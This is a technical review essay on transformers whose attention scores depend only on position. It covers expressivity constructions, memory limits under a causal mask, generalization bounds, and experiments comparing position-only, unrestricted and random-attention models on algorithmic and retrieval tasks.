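A single positional head cannot find a token whose position varies between inputs. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia and colleagues consider a one-layer model that returns the token with the most attention weight. Suppose the head acts positionally and gives the right answer on some input. If the answer then swaps places with another token, each position keeps the same weight, so the model returns the wrong token.

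Position-only attention can solve the task with a second layer and an MLP. *Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) gives the example pairs A 4, B 3, C 6, F 1, E 2. Suppose the query is C and, for brevity, that each pair occupies one position.

1. In the first layer, every position attends to the last one, which holds the query. Each pair now has its own copy of C.
2. The MLP at each position compares the query with the key there. It keeps the value if they match and writes 0 if they don't.
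3. In the second layer, the last position attends equally to all five pairs and receives the average of what they hold. Its MLP multiplies the average by 5 to recover the sum.

The comparison takes only a small MLP. Number the letters by their place in the alphabet, let t be the key minus the query, and let V be a number at least as large as any value. For values v between 0 and V, the MLP can compute

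ReLU(v − Vt) + ReLU(v + Vt) − v − V|t|

This equals v when t is 0, and 0 when t is any other whole number. The term |t| is ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). With V = 10, the pair C 6 has t = 0 and gives 6 + 6 − 6 − 0 = 6, while B 3 has t = −1 and gives 13 + 0 − 3 − 10 = 0.

| | A 4 | B 3 | C 6 | F 1 | E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key minus query | −2 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| MLP output | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The last position receives an average of 1.2 and turns it into 6, the right answer. If keys and values are separate tokens, the model still needs only two layers, because a second head in the first layer can copy each key to the position of its value. For an input of six positions, the general theorem would allow six layers for a single round.

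This trick depends on broadcasting every query to every key-value pair, so the width has to grow with the number of queries. If a key can occur more than once, its values are added together, and returning only the most recent one requires an additional mechanism.

Chains of lookups also take more layers with position-only attention. Suppose each value is the key for the next lookup and all the keys are different. Every position, not just the last, can collect the sum in step 3 and compare it with its own key in the same layer, so following k links takes k + 1 layers. Sanford and colleagues show that unrestricted attention can solve the k-hop task in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers with one head per layer, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For 16 hops, that is six layers, compared with 17 for 16 broadcast lookups, even though the k-hop task also requires finding the latest occurrence each time and answering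 for every position.

### Why a causal mask blocks the lookup

Both the Beneš network and the broadcast need information to travel from later positions to earlier ones, which a causal mask prevents. If the query comes last, the broadcast can't copy it to the pairs, so nothing computed at their positions can depend on it.

This hardly matters in an unrestricted model, because the query can still direct the last position's attention to the matching key. In a position-only model, the last position's attention weights are the same for every query. Each head outputs a fixed mixture of the earlier positions' values, plus a contribution from the last position itself, so the part that comes from the pairs does not depend on the query.

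Let d_V be the number of values that a head delivers and b the number of bits in each. With L layers and H heads per layer, everything that the last position ever learns about the pairs fits into L · H · d_V numbers, or L · H · d_V · b bits. If there are m pairs and each value takes v bits, a model that answers every possible query correctly must satisfy

L · H · d_V · b ≥ m · v

Otherwise, two different lists of values would produce the same numbers at the last position, and the model would answer any given query the same way for both lists.

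The argument extends to models that only have to be right most of the time, using a problem called INDEX. Alice has a string of m bits, and Bob has a position in the string. Alice sends Bob a single message, from which he has to work out the bit at his position with a probability of at least 2/3. Haris and Onak prove the standard result that the message must have a length proportional to m, even if Alice and Bob may use randomness. Alice can use her bits as the values of m keys, run the model on the pairs, and send Bob the L · H · d_V numbers. Bob then adds his query and finishes the computation at the last position. If the model could do the lookup with far fewer than m bits, Alice and Bob could beat the bound.

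*Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) uses the INDEX bound in the same way for recurrent models, which process text with a fixed-size memory. The last position of a position-only transformer has a similar constraint under a causal mask.

In a model with 4 layers, 8 heads per layer and 16 numbers of 16 bits per head, the last position can receive at most 8,192 bits about the pairs, which is enough for 1,024 values of 8 bits. Making the MLPs larger does not raise this limit. More numerical precision can, in principle, because a single number with enough digits could encode the whole list.

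Ordinary attention avoids the limit by keeping all the keys and values in memory until the query arrives. Haris and Onak show that any algorithm that generates text with ordinary attention needs memory proportional to the number of tokens times the length of their vectors, provided the vectors are not very short.

The order of the input matters as much as the mask. If the query comes first, every pair can attend back to it, and the broadcast lookup works again. It also works if the pairs are repeated after the query, because the second copies can attend back to it. Order matters for recurrent language models too, because a model that gets the question after the document has to store every fact in the document instead of just the one it needs. When Arora and colleagues repeated the prompt for 16 of these models, scores rose by an average of 11 points across six tasks.

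A mask can also be an advantage. In a causally masked head with positional scores, adding tokens to the end of the input doesn't change the attention of earlier positions. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) uses this to prove that if such a head selects the correct target for every position at one length, those positions keep their correct targets in longer inputs. The result doesn't guarantee correct targets for the new positions.

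### Gathering first and computing afterwards

Two theoretical papers from 2026 use heads with purely positional scores as building blocks.

*When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues, 2026) constructs a transformer that predicts the next token from the last M tokens, each of which can take R values. The first M layers have one head each, and each head copies one token of the window to the last position. The final layer uses an MLP as a lookup table from windows to predictions. With M = 10 and R = 4, the model has 11 layers and vectors of 25 numbers, but its MLP needs 4¹⁰ − 1 hidden units, more than a million.

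Position-only attention can therefore express any function of a bounded window. This also holds under a causal mask, because only the last position has to gather information. The construction stays just within the limit derived above. Ten tokens with four possible values each contain 20 bits, and ten heads that each deliver one of these values carry exactly 20 bits.

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) uses a much smaller MLP because it considers functions with more structure. Any function of T bits is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether a subset of the bits contains an even number of ones. The paper's construction handles weighted sums of at most T parities, and in the version analysed, each parity covers the same number of bits, D. In the first layer, one position per parity attends evenly to the D bits in its subset and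 receives their average. For D = 3 the average is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the MLP has to turn these into 1, 0, 1 and 0. This takes 4(D + 1) hidden units, or 16 when D = 3. A second attention layer then adds up the parities, multiplied by their weights.

The scores in the first layer must grow with log T, since otherwise the many positions outside the subset would together receive too much of the weight. The subsets are part of the function and stay the same for every input, so the scores don't need to depend on content.

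A claim that a task needs content-based scores therefore has to specify the depth, the width and the mask. For example, one positional head without an MLP cannot do key lookup, but two unmasked positional layers with an MLP can. With a causal mask and the query at the end, success depends on how much the model has to remember. The masked model with room for 8,192 bits cannot look up one of 2,000 eight-bit values, which take up 16,000 bits. Thirty such values take up only 240 bits, so this limit would not explain a failure on a list of 30.

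## Does position-only attention need fewer training examples?

Position-only attention can express a great deal, but training still has to find suitable weights from a limited number of examples. In theory, the restriction stops errors in the scores from compounding through the layers, which should reduce the number of examples needed, but it also makes some tasks require more layers, which should increase it. In experiments by Back de Luca and colleagues, position-only and unrestricted models needed similar amounts of data to learn numerical tasks, but the position-only model needed more for the k-hop task.

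### A bound on the generalization gap

A model usually has a higher loss on new examples than on its training examples, because training fitted the weights to those particular examples. The difference is called the generalization gap. A generalization bound is a guaranteed upper limit on this gap, given the number of training examples.

The guarantee depends on the variety of functions the model could have learned, since a very flexible model can match its training data by coincidence. One measure of this variety is the covering number, the smallest number of functions needed for every function the model can compute to be close to one of them on the training inputs. Norm-based bounds limit this number by capping the size of the weight matrices. If the weights are small, a slight change to them hardly affects the output, so a modest number of functions is enough to approximate all the others.

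Theorem 6.1 of Back de Luca and colleagues is a norm-based bound for position-only models. It covers models that return one number, with the inputs and position vectors scaled to length 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, all models within the caps satisfy

|loss on new examples − loss on training examples| ≤ Õ( (H · L_σ · B₂)^(cL) · B₂,₁ · √(log(Hdmn) / m) + √(log(1/δ) / m) )

where both losses are averages.

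| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m | Number of training examples |
| n | Number of positions |
| L, H | Number of layers, and of heads in each layer |
| d | Size of the longest content, position, value or output vector |
| L_σ | The most by which the MLP's activation function can magnify a difference (1 for ReLU) |
| B₂ | Cap on how much any value or MLP matrix can lengthen a vector (its spectral norm), and on the length of the vector that reads out the answer |
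| B₂,₁ | Cap on the sum of the column lengths of any value matrix, MLP matrix or product of query and key matrices |
| c | An unspecified constant |
| δ | The probability that the guarantee fails |
| Õ | Leaves out constant factors and some logarithms |

The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, apart from the logarithm, so halving it takes about four times as many examples. A bound ten times larger needs about a hundred times as many examples to give the same guarantee. The length n matters little because it appears only inside a logarithm. For unrestricted attention, *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (2026) gives a bound that does not depend on length, by capping the sum of the absolute values in each matrix.

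### Why fixed scores help

To count the functions in the cover, Back de Luca and colleagues track how a small error in one layer's output grows in the next. In a position-only layer, the error reaches attention only through the values, and averaging the values can't increase the largest error. Only the value matrix and the two MLP matrices can magnify it, by a factor of at most L_σ · B₂³.

In an unrestricted layer, the same error also enters the queries and keys. It shifts the scores by an amount that depends on the size of the query and key matrices, which changes the positions the layer draws on. The next layer receives this larger error and can magnify it again. According to Back de Luca and colleagues, the bound would therefore gain a factor of B_QK^O(L), where B_QK caps the spectral norm of the query–key product and the exponent is proportional to the number of layers, L.

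They compare against the bound for unrestricted attention in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2022), where a cap on the query–key norm is also raised to a power proportional to L. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) likewise describes the 2022 bound as depending on factors that propagate from layer to layer.

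If the exponent is exactly L and B_QK is 5, the extra factor for four layers is 5⁴ = 625, and the guarantee requires about 390,000 (625²) times as many examples.

The query and key norms still matter in Theorem 6.1, because these matrices are learned and the cover must include the possible choices. But the norms enter the bound once, through B₂,₁, instead of once per layer. They also don't need to be large. With eight positions, a score lead of 10 gives a nearly clean route, as shown earlier. If the encodings are one-hot and all the other scores are 0, the column lengths of the query–key product add up to at most 80, regardless of the numbers the model processes.

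### The price of extra layers

The factor (H · L_σ · B₂)^(cL) grows exponentially with depth, so the advantage is clear only when both models have the same number of layers. As a rough comparison, suppose each layer multiplies the bound by g, and unrestricted attention multiplies it by a further b per layer. For one round of communication among 30 machines, the constructions described earlier take ten position-only layers or two unrestricted ones. Leaving other factors aside, the position-only bound is smaller only if g¹⁰ < (gb)², or b > g⁴. If g is 4, b must exceed 256.

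Part of this growth comes from joining the heads' outputs side by side, which can increase the vectors' norm in every layer and puts H inside the exponential factor. Back de Luca and colleagues note that scaling each layer's output to a norm of at most 1 would move H outside that factor. If the network also used ReLU and matrices that never increase a vector's norm, the bound would no longer grow exponentially with depth.

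### Finding the minimum in one layer or three

Finding the minimum of n numbers illustrates both sides of the trade-off. An unrestricted model can do this approximately with a single layer. Its attention head gives each number x a score of −βx, so the smallest number gets the highest score. Each position's vector also needs a constant entry, so that the query doesn't depend on the number at its own position. A larger β makes softmax favour the smallest number more sharply.

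Take eight numbers, seven of which are 0.1 above the minimum. The weight on the minimum is

1 / (1 + 7e^(−0.1β))

For this weight to be at least 0.99, e^(0.1β) must be at least 7 × 99 = 693, so β must be at least about 65. The query–key product must therefore have a spectral norm of about 65 or more. A position-only head needs a score difference of only 6.5 to put the same weight on its chosen position, because that position doesn't depend on the numbers.

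| Gap between the minimum and the other seven | Multiplier, unrestricted | Score difference, position-only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.1 | 65 | 6.5 |
| 0.01 | 654 | 6.5 |

These figures are somewhat unfair to the unrestricted model, which has to return the minimum, not its position, so confusing two nearly equal numbers does little harm. With a multiplier of 65, the error is at most about 0.015, which occurs when the other seven numbers are all about 0.03 above the minimum. But reducing the largest possible error to 0.001 takes a multiplier of about 970.

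Large inputs make this harder, because the bounds assume inputs of length 1. If the numbers go up to 1,000, scaling them down shrinks a gap of 0.1 to 0.0001, and the multiplier rises to about 65,000. This is probably what Back de Luca and colleagues mean when they warn that the unrestricted model can depend much more heavily on how large the numbers are.

The position-only tree avoids this problem, but it needs log₂ n layers. The MLP that takes the minimum of two numbers has B₂ = 2, since its first matrix can double a vector's length and its second doesn't increase it. With two heads and ReLU, H · L_σ · B₂ is 4, so the depth factor is 4^(c log₂ n), or n^(2c), which is exponential in the number of layers but only polynomial in the input length. If c is 1, the factor rises from 64 for eight numbers to about a million for a thousand, while the unrestricted model's multiplier rises only from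 65 to 115 when the gap is 0.1. The theory therefore favours position-only attention for short lists with small gaps, and unrestricted attention for long lists with large gaps.

### How much data did the trained models need?

Back de Luca and colleagues trained both kinds of model on five tasks with lists of eight numbers: sorting and the cumulative sum, minimum, median and maximum-sum subarray (the largest total of any unbroken stretch so far). Each model had four layers with two heads. They varied the number of training examples from 5,000 to 50,000 and drew the test lists from the same distribution. Across ten runs, the median test loss of both models fell on every task as the number of examples increased.

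The theory favours position-only attention when both models have the same depth, as they did here, but neither model was better in every case. The table gives median squared errors, in millionths, from a related experiment with the same training set-up.

| Task | Position-only | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| Cumulative minimum | 10.3 | 1.7 |
| Sorting | 120 | 905 |

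The unrestricted model's error was about a sixth of the position-only model's on finding the minimum, while the position-only model's error was less than a seventh of the unrestricted model's on sorting. In another test, with 30,000 examples and lists of 2 to 32 numbers, the two models had similar losses on familiar data. Their losses rose slightly with list length, which suggests that both need more examples for longer lists.

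On the k-hop task, however, the position-only model needed more data than the unrestricted one, in tests with up to three hops, sequences of 30 tokens and eight layers. Back de Luca and colleagues attribute this to the task, which favors content-based matching. But they also applied a causal mask to both models, which blocks some of the routes used in their expressivity proof. The position-only model may therefore have needed more data partly because it had too few layers or heads, and adding layers did improve its results.

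### How loose are the guarantees?

An upper bound can't show which model learns faster in practice, because the true gap may be far below the bound. The model with the larger bound may therefore have the smaller gap.

We can estimate how loose Theorem 6.1 is for the three-layer tree by taking numbers between −1 and 1 and setting c and the hidden constants to 1, which is generous. The depth factor of 64 and the B₂,₁ of 80 together multiply the first term of the bound by 5,120, so that term falls below 1 only after about 660 million examples. A gap of 1 would still be a poor result, since the squared error can't exceed 4. The trained models learned the task well from at most 50,000 examples.

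Lintilhac and Shaikh found a similar discrepancy with a different kind of bound, one that depends on the function to be learned and on how sensitive the trained model is to small changes in its weights. One of their examples is a function of 20 bits made up of ten two-bit parities. Their fully analytic bound becomes informative at about 2 billion examples, although 20 bits have only about a million possible settings. When they replaced one term with a measurement on their constructed model, the bound became informative at 8,192 examples. A bound can come close to practical sample sizes, but this one assumes an idealized learner that finds a solution whose weights are no larger, and no more sensitive to small changes, than those of the constructed model.

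### Will gradient descent find the routes?

Theorem 6.1 also leaves open whether training can reach a low loss. Back de Luca and colleagues combine it with their expressivity theorem to argue that position-only models can learn any task in the MPC model, because suitable weights exist and, with enough examples, a low training loss implies a low loss on new data. But the argument concerns empirical risk minimization, which means choosing the weights with the lowest training loss. Gradient descent makes repeated small improvements and may stop at weights with a higher training loss.

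Position-only attention can learn positional patterns in a simple case. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) simulates gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Three heads had to learn to attend to three relevant positions, of unequal importance, among 40. Each head began with nearly equal attention to all positions and with value matrices set to zero. The heads first competed for the most important position, then learned the second and the third, and came to specialize in different positions.

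The heads also compensated for one another's errors during training. While the third head still put some attention on the first position, the first head temporarily learned a negative contribution that canceled the resulting error. This contribution shrank as the third head's attention moved away from that position.

The simulation makes it plausible that training can learn fixed routes one at a time, but it doesn't measure how many examples this takes. It also doesn't cover deep models in which one layer's routes are useful only once later layers can process what they deliver. In the lookup described earlier, for example, copying the query to every pair is useless until the MLP can compare it with the keys. Back de Luca and colleagues suspect that the k-hop task creates a difficulty of this sort, where good weights exist but are hard to find by training, though they did not analyse the training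 dynamics.

### Why bounds for unfamiliar data say even less

Theorem 6.1 applies only when new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. Other bounds cover a change of distribution, usually by adding a term for how much the two distributions differ. Back de Luca and colleagues examined a bound of this kind from Mansour and colleagues (2009) and found it too loose for their purpose.

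The added term in that bound is called the discrepancy. Any two functions that the model could represent may disagree by different amounts on test data and on training data. The discrepancy is the largest difference between those two amounts across all pairs of functions.

Suppose the task is finding the minimum of a long list. The training lists contain whole numbers from 0 to 3, and the test lists contain whole numbers from 0 to 4. As shown earlier, a position-only model that can compute the minimum can also compute the maximum. Almost every long list contains both the smallest and largest numbers allowed, so the minimum and maximum differ by 3 on the training lists and by 4 on the test lists. The discrepancy is therefore at least 1.

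More training data can't reduce this figure. Even for a model that computes the minimum perfectly, the bound can't guarantee an error below 1, which is 25% of the largest test number. The bound is weak because it covers every function the model could represent, including the maximum, which training on minima would never favour. Back de Luca and colleagues did not analyse every alternative, but they note that the bounds in a 2022 survey of the field all depend similarly on the worst case. An unrestricted model can also approximate both the minimum and the maximum, so this bound can't distinguish between the two kinds of attention.

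## Which algorithmic tasks can position-only models learn?

Because the bounds provide little information about performance on unfamiliar data, Back de Luca and colleagues tested trained models on it. Their position-only models learned all five numeric tasks and performed far better than unrestricted models on numbers larger than any in training. They did poorly on the k-hop task but well on a task that mixes text and numbers, even though it involves matching categories by content.

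### Numbers outside the training range

For lists of n numbers, each model has ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 layers, so lists of eight take four layers. Each layer has two heads, and the MLPs have 64 hidden units. The position-only model uses its one-hot encodings only to compute attention scores, while the unrestricted model receives them alongside the numbers. Both models also get an empty position as scratch space and are trained on the final answers without intermediate steps.

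To make each training list, the researchers drew two random bounds between −2 and 2, then drew every number in the list from between those bounds. For the widest test, they drew the bounds from between −20 and 20 and discarded any pair in which both fell between −2 and 2. Fewer than 0.4% of the resulting eight-number lists contain only values between −2 and 2.

The table gives median squared errors in millionths, adjusted for the size of the numbers to show relative accuracy. For the last column, the researchers briefly retrained only the value matrices, using the larger numbers.

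| Task | Attention | Training range | Ten times wider | After retraining values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum | Position-only | 6.1 | 1,310 | 13 |
| Cumulative sum | Unrestricted | 5.2 | 1,090,000 | 123,000 |
| Cumulative minimum | Position-only | 10.3 | 392 | 22 |
| Cumulative minimum | Unrestricted | 1.7 | 139,000 | 40,000 |
| Sorting | Position-only | 120 | 737 | 123 |
| Sorting | Unrestricted | 905 | 518,000 | 69,000 |

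On the wider range, the unrestricted model's error was about 830 times the position-only model's for the sum, 350 times for the minimum and 700 times for sorting. The position-only model was also more stable on the cumulative median and the maximum-sum subarray.

The position-only model was only relatively stable, since its error rose about sixfold on sorting and more than 200-fold on the sum. Back de Luca and colleagues also tried a stricter measure, in which they rounded the outputs and counted a list as wrong if any entry was wrong. They expected accuracy to drop rapidly as the range widened, but the position-only model stayed well ahead on all five tasks.

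The gap also depends on list length. In tests on numbers up to three times larger than in training, the unrestricted model got worse quickly as lists grew from 2 to 32 numbers, while the position-only model declined much less.

### Why larger numbers disturb the scores

Back de Luca and colleagues attribute the result to algorithmic alignment, the idea that a network generalizes better when it is structured like an algorithm for the task. A simpler property probably explains much of it.

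Suppose the MLPs have no added constants, as in the formula used for the generalization bound. If we multiply every input by 10, the attention weights of a position-only model stay the same, so the heads' outputs grow tenfold. The MLPs preserve this scaling because ReLU(10z) = 10 · ReLU(z), so the network's final answer is also exactly ten times larger. The correct answers to all five tasks scale in the same way. For example, multiplying a list by 10 multiplies its minimum, sum and median by 10, as well as every entry of the sorted list. A position-only model that is right on small numbers is therefore also right on large ones.

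The test suits this property because its lists are very nearly training lists multiplied by ten (the discarding step removes only 1% of the pairs of bounds). A task such as counting how many numbers exceed 1 would be harder, since its answers don't scale with the inputs. Exact proportionality would have kept the relative errors unchanged, but they rose, so the trained networks presumably contain some constants, such as the biases that linear layers often have.

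In an unrestricted model, by contrast, larger numbers change the scores. For example, a head could find the cumulative minimum by giving each number x a score of −10x and subtracting 50 from the score of every later position, which should be ignored. If the training numbers lie between −2 and 2, their content scores differ by at most 40, so the penalty of 50 is enough. With numbers between −20 and 20, the scores can differ by 400, and the head can then pick numbers from later positions. If the query also contains content, that part of the score grows with the square of the scale.

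This would explain the shifting attention maps of the unrestricted sorting model described earlier. A second list, of only 2s and −2s, produced similar shifts. A changed map isn't necessarily a mistake, since a head that selects the minimum could safely concentrate more sharply on it. But the retraining experiment also suggests that the scores are a source of the error. New value matrices change what the heads output but not the first layer's scores. They brought the position-only model nearly back to its original accuracy, while the unrestricted model's error remained at least 500 times larger. This evidence isn't conclusive, because new value matrices can indirectly change the scores in an unrestricted model's later layers.

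### Do other designs close the gap?

A poor positional encoding does not seem to explain the unrestricted model's worse results. Rotary encodings reduced its error on large numbers, but it remained far behind the position-only model on all five tasks. The position-only model also did better on all five with binary and sinusoidal encodings.

The binary result is a little surprising because the code has only three entries for eight positions, which, as shown earlier, can't make every position attend most strongly to the one before it. The trained models evidently learned other solutions, and Back de Luca and colleagues remark that the solutions a model learns need not resemble textbook diagrams of algorithms.

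Another possible explanation is that the model was too large and overfit. The researchers therefore trained smaller unrestricted models on the sum and the minimum, with one layer or four and with narrower MLPs. Narrowing the MLPs made the errors on large numbers worse. One-layer models did slightly better than four-layer ones, but no small model matched position-only attention.

They also compared seven ways of feeding in numbers and positions, using the cumulative sum and sorting. They conclude that, for large numbers, the model should use positional encodings, compute attention scores from them alone, and keep them out of the values. One variant departed only from the last recommendation, by adding encodings to the content of an otherwise position-only model. The scaling argument suggests that this would hurt because the encodings stay the same size when the numbers grow.

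This conclusion sits awkwardly with their expressivity proof, which stores a unique number for each position in the content so that the MLP can tell positions apart. Sorting can do without it, however. Let u and v be the numbers that a position's two heads deliver, and w the position's own number. The MLP computes

min(v, w) + |u − v|

Take the pair 4 and 3. At the left position, both heads fetch the right-hand number, so u = v = 3 and w = 4, giving 3 + 0 = 3. At the right position, the first head fetches the position's own number and the second fetches its neighbour's, so u = w = 3 and v = 4, giving 3 + 1 = 4. Both positions run the same MLP, but the left keeps the smaller number and the right keeps the larger because the heads put the numbers in different slots at each position. The formula needs no constants, so it works at any scale.

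As a third comparison, Back de Luca and colleagues tested graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a graph. These tasks have no natural graph, so they linked either every position to every other or one central position to all the rest. Two standard types of graph network failed even within the training range, with squared errors of 0.19 on sorting and 3.7 to 4.0 on the cumulative sum.

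Under the sampling scheme above, a model that returned the list's average at every position would have an expected error of 0.19 on sorting. On the cumulative sum, returning 4.5 times the average at every position would give an error of about 3.9. Compared with these baselines, the graph networks seem to have learned almost nothing about order. One of the two types, the graph convolutional network, also mixes positions without regard to content, so this kind of mixing is not enough on its own. The model must also be able to learn different mixing weights for different positions.

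### Following a chain of letters

The k-hop task, which Sanford and colleagues designed, has no such fixed routes. In the sequence d c b a d b a, the last letter is a. Its previous occurrence is followed by d, so the one-hop answer is d. The previous occurrence of that d is followed by c, so the two-hop answer is c. The result of the first hop determines where the model has to look for the second.

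Back de Luca and colleagues used up to three hops and sequences of 30 letters from a to e. With 50,000 training examples, unrestricted models reached nearly zero loss with as few as three layers. Sanford and colleagues' construction also uses three layers for three hops. Position-only models generally did worse and needed many more layers to come close.

Back de Luca and colleagues say that this validates their theory, but their theorem only gives a depth that is sufficient, so the eight layers in the sample-size test could still have been enough. The sufficient depth for 30 machines is 10 layers for one round of communication and 30 layers for three rounds. The experiment also used a causal mask, which the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover.

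Limited capacity is an unlikely explanation, because thirty letters from a five-letter alphabet contain only about 70 bits, which the heads of eight layers could easily bring to the last position. The difficulty of finding good weights is a more likely explanation. Back de Luca and colleagues ran several trials, and all gave poor results on unfamiliar data.

For that test, the researchers replaced the letters a to e with f to j, which never appeared in training. Both the position-only and the unrestricted models failed. The researchers relate the position-only failure to the task's need for routes that change with the input, but this can't explain why unrestricted attention also failed.

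The design of the test is a more likely reason. Each letter has its own learned embedding and its own row in the output layer. Training never adjusts the embeddings of f to j, and because those letters are never the right answer, it can only make the model less likely to output them. Even a model with a perfect procedure for following the chain would have trouble naming the letter at the end. The result is therefore weak evidence about either kind of attention.

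### Matching categories by content

In the mixed task, the input lists eight categories with a number for each, then ends with a request about four of them. For example, the request might be for the minimum of Cat5, Cat8, Cat11 and Cat20. If their values are 1.23, 2.23, 4.10 and 2.75, the answer is 1.23. The list also contains two decoys without values, such as Cat+7, at random positions.

Back de Luca and colleagues trained three-layer models on three versions of a task. One version asked for the minimum, one for the sum, and one for either the minimum or the maximum. Both kinds of attention fitted the training data, but the position-only model did considerably better on the unfamiliar tests in all three versions. Those tests combined category numbers from 21 to 40 instead of 1 to 20, values up to ten times larger, and decoys with different punctuation.

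The broadcast lookup described earlier applies here because the request always comes at the end, so the model can find Cat8 wherever it stands without content-based scores. The decoys make the task harder. In one published example, a decoy stands between a category and its value, so attending one place back from the value isn't enough. The model has to collect several earlier items at the value's position and use the MLP to select the relevant one.

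All four comparisons can run at the same time because the request includes every category from the start. In the k-hop task, the second search can't begin until the first has finished. Back de Luca and colleagues call the former static pattern matching and the latter dynamic pattern matching, and they expect position-only attention to suit the static kind.

The new categories also differed less from the training data than the new letters did. The model reads text as characters, so Cat28 is a new combination of symbols it saw in training, and the answer is a number, which the model can output without using an untrained row of the output layer. Because the values changed along with the categories, the results don't show how much of the advantage comes from better matching and how much from better handling of large numbers.

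The position-only model also had lower errors on unfamiliar data than a fine-tuned GPT-2 large, a 2019 language model. Back de Luca and colleagues caution that this doesn't suggest the model is better than language models at general reasoning about text.

### How far random patterns can go

MixiT, the static model from Dong and colleagues, is at a disadvantage because its attention scores are random and training can't improve them. The researchers compared it with an ordinary Llama-type transformer and with Frozen-QK, whose scores still depend on content. They tuned every model's settings for each task.

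| Task | Ordinary | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.58% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition modulo 599 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking balanced parentheses | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Memorizing random pairs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |
| k-hop, up to 16 hops | 99.99% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Retrieval, up to 30 pairs | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |

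MixiT performed about as well as the ordinary transformer on the first five tasks. Addition suits static mixing because both numbers always have ten digits, so each digit has a fixed position and the MLPs can decode every sum in the same way. But the test problems also used ten-digit numbers, so the perfect score doesn't show whether MixiT can add longer ones.

More heads give the MLPs more mixtures to use. MixiT improved on addition and parentheses as the number of heads rose, and the best settings for both tasks had 64 heads. The gain eventually levels off because, at a fixed overall width, each head becomes narrower. On the Yelp reviews, the number of heads made no difference. Dong and colleagues infer that a review's sentiment can largely be judged from its words taken together, without looking up particular details.

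Random mixing can also fail in deep networks, where the vectors at different positions may become increasingly alike. Dong and colleagues observed this in a design by Zhong and Andreas (2024), which trains only the embeddings and the output layer. That design scored 100% on addition with two layers but only 23.53% with eight. MixiT scored 100% with two, eight and sixteen layers. It avoids the problem because each position keeps its own vector and the random mixture is small.

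### Memorizing pairs and looking them up

The memorization and retrieval tasks both involve keys and values, but they test different abilities. In the memorization task, the pairs stay the same throughout training, so a model can store them in its weights. In the retrieval task, every sequence has new pairs, which the model has to read from the input.

To measure storage, Dong and colleagues used smaller models and 512² random pairs, each with a 9-bit value, for a total of about 2.36 million bits. They also trained a model called Frozen-MLP, whose MLPs keep their random starting weights.

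| Model | Pairs remembered | Trainable parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 790,400 | 2.98 |
| Frozen-QK | 69% | 724,352 | 2.25 |
| MixiT | 67% | 724,736 | 2.18 |
| Frozen-MLP | 19% | 394,880 | 1.13 |

The discussion of these results swaps the figures for Frozen-QK and Frozen-MLP, but the arithmetic supports the order given here. Freezing the MLPs reduced capacity the most, even after accounting for the smaller number of trainable parameters. MixiT and Frozen-QK stored almost the same amount, so making attention scores depend on content made little difference while the query and key matrices stayed frozen. The ordinary model memorized everything, so 2.98 is only a lower limit on its capacity.

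The pattern is reversed on retrieval, where Frozen-MLP scored 100% and MixiT scored 11.24%. MixiT did worse than picking one of the values in the sequence at random, which would be right 13.3% of the time on average because the number of pairs varies evenly from 1 to 30. MixiT apparently learned nothing about which value belongs to which key.

Lack of capacity doesn't explain this failure. Each value is one of 127 symbols, or about 7 bits, so thirty values take about 210 bits. The keys take roughly as much again. MixiT's best retrieval model had two layers of four heads, and each head delivers 256 numbers to the last position. The total of 2,048 numbers is ample, even under the causal-mask limit derived earlier.

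Dong and colleagues argue that MixiT fails because it can't form induction heads, the mechanism that transformers typically use for retrieval. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a two-layer version of this mechanism. In the first layer, each token attends to the previous one by position alone, so a value also receives a copy of its key. In the second, the query attends to the position that holds a copy of the same key and retrieves the value there. This second step needs attention scores that depend on content.

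Frozen-QK learned both steps. In its first layer, each token attended to the previous token, and in its second, the query attended to the correct value. Dong and colleagues also prove that a single layer with frozen random query and key matrices can approximate any continuous causal function on a bounded set of inputs, given enough heads. They add that MixiT can't do this because its mixing is linear. That holds for its attention alone, but its MLPs are nonlinear, and the unmasked lookup described earlier shows that fixed routes and MLPs can retrieve a value without an induction head.

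MixiT's random patterns make such an alternative hard to learn. Each position has its own random weights, and the query's position depends on the number of pairs, so the model has to learn thirty different decodings, each from only about 1,300 of the 40,000 training sequences. A trained positional pattern could attend to the same positions relative to the query in every case, such as two places back.

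The k-hop test had up to 16 hops and sequences of length 100, making it much harder than Back de Luca and colleagues' test. All the models had five layers, one fewer than Sanford and colleagues' construction uses for 16 hops, yet the ordinary transformer reached 99.99%.

### Random patterns in language models

Dong and colleagues also trained language models on Wikipedia articles and educational web pages. They report log perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. On Wikipedia, MixiT scored 3.73 and the ordinary transformer 2.78. If the logarithms are natural, MixiT's perplexity was e^0.95, or about 2.6, times the transformer's.

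| Model | Wikipedia, log perplexity | Ratio to ordinary | Web pages, log perplexity | Ratio to ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.78 | 1 | 3.05 | 1 |
| Frozen-QK | 3.07 | 1.3 | 3.16 | 1.1 |
| MixiT | 3.73 | 2.6 | 4.08 | 2.8 |

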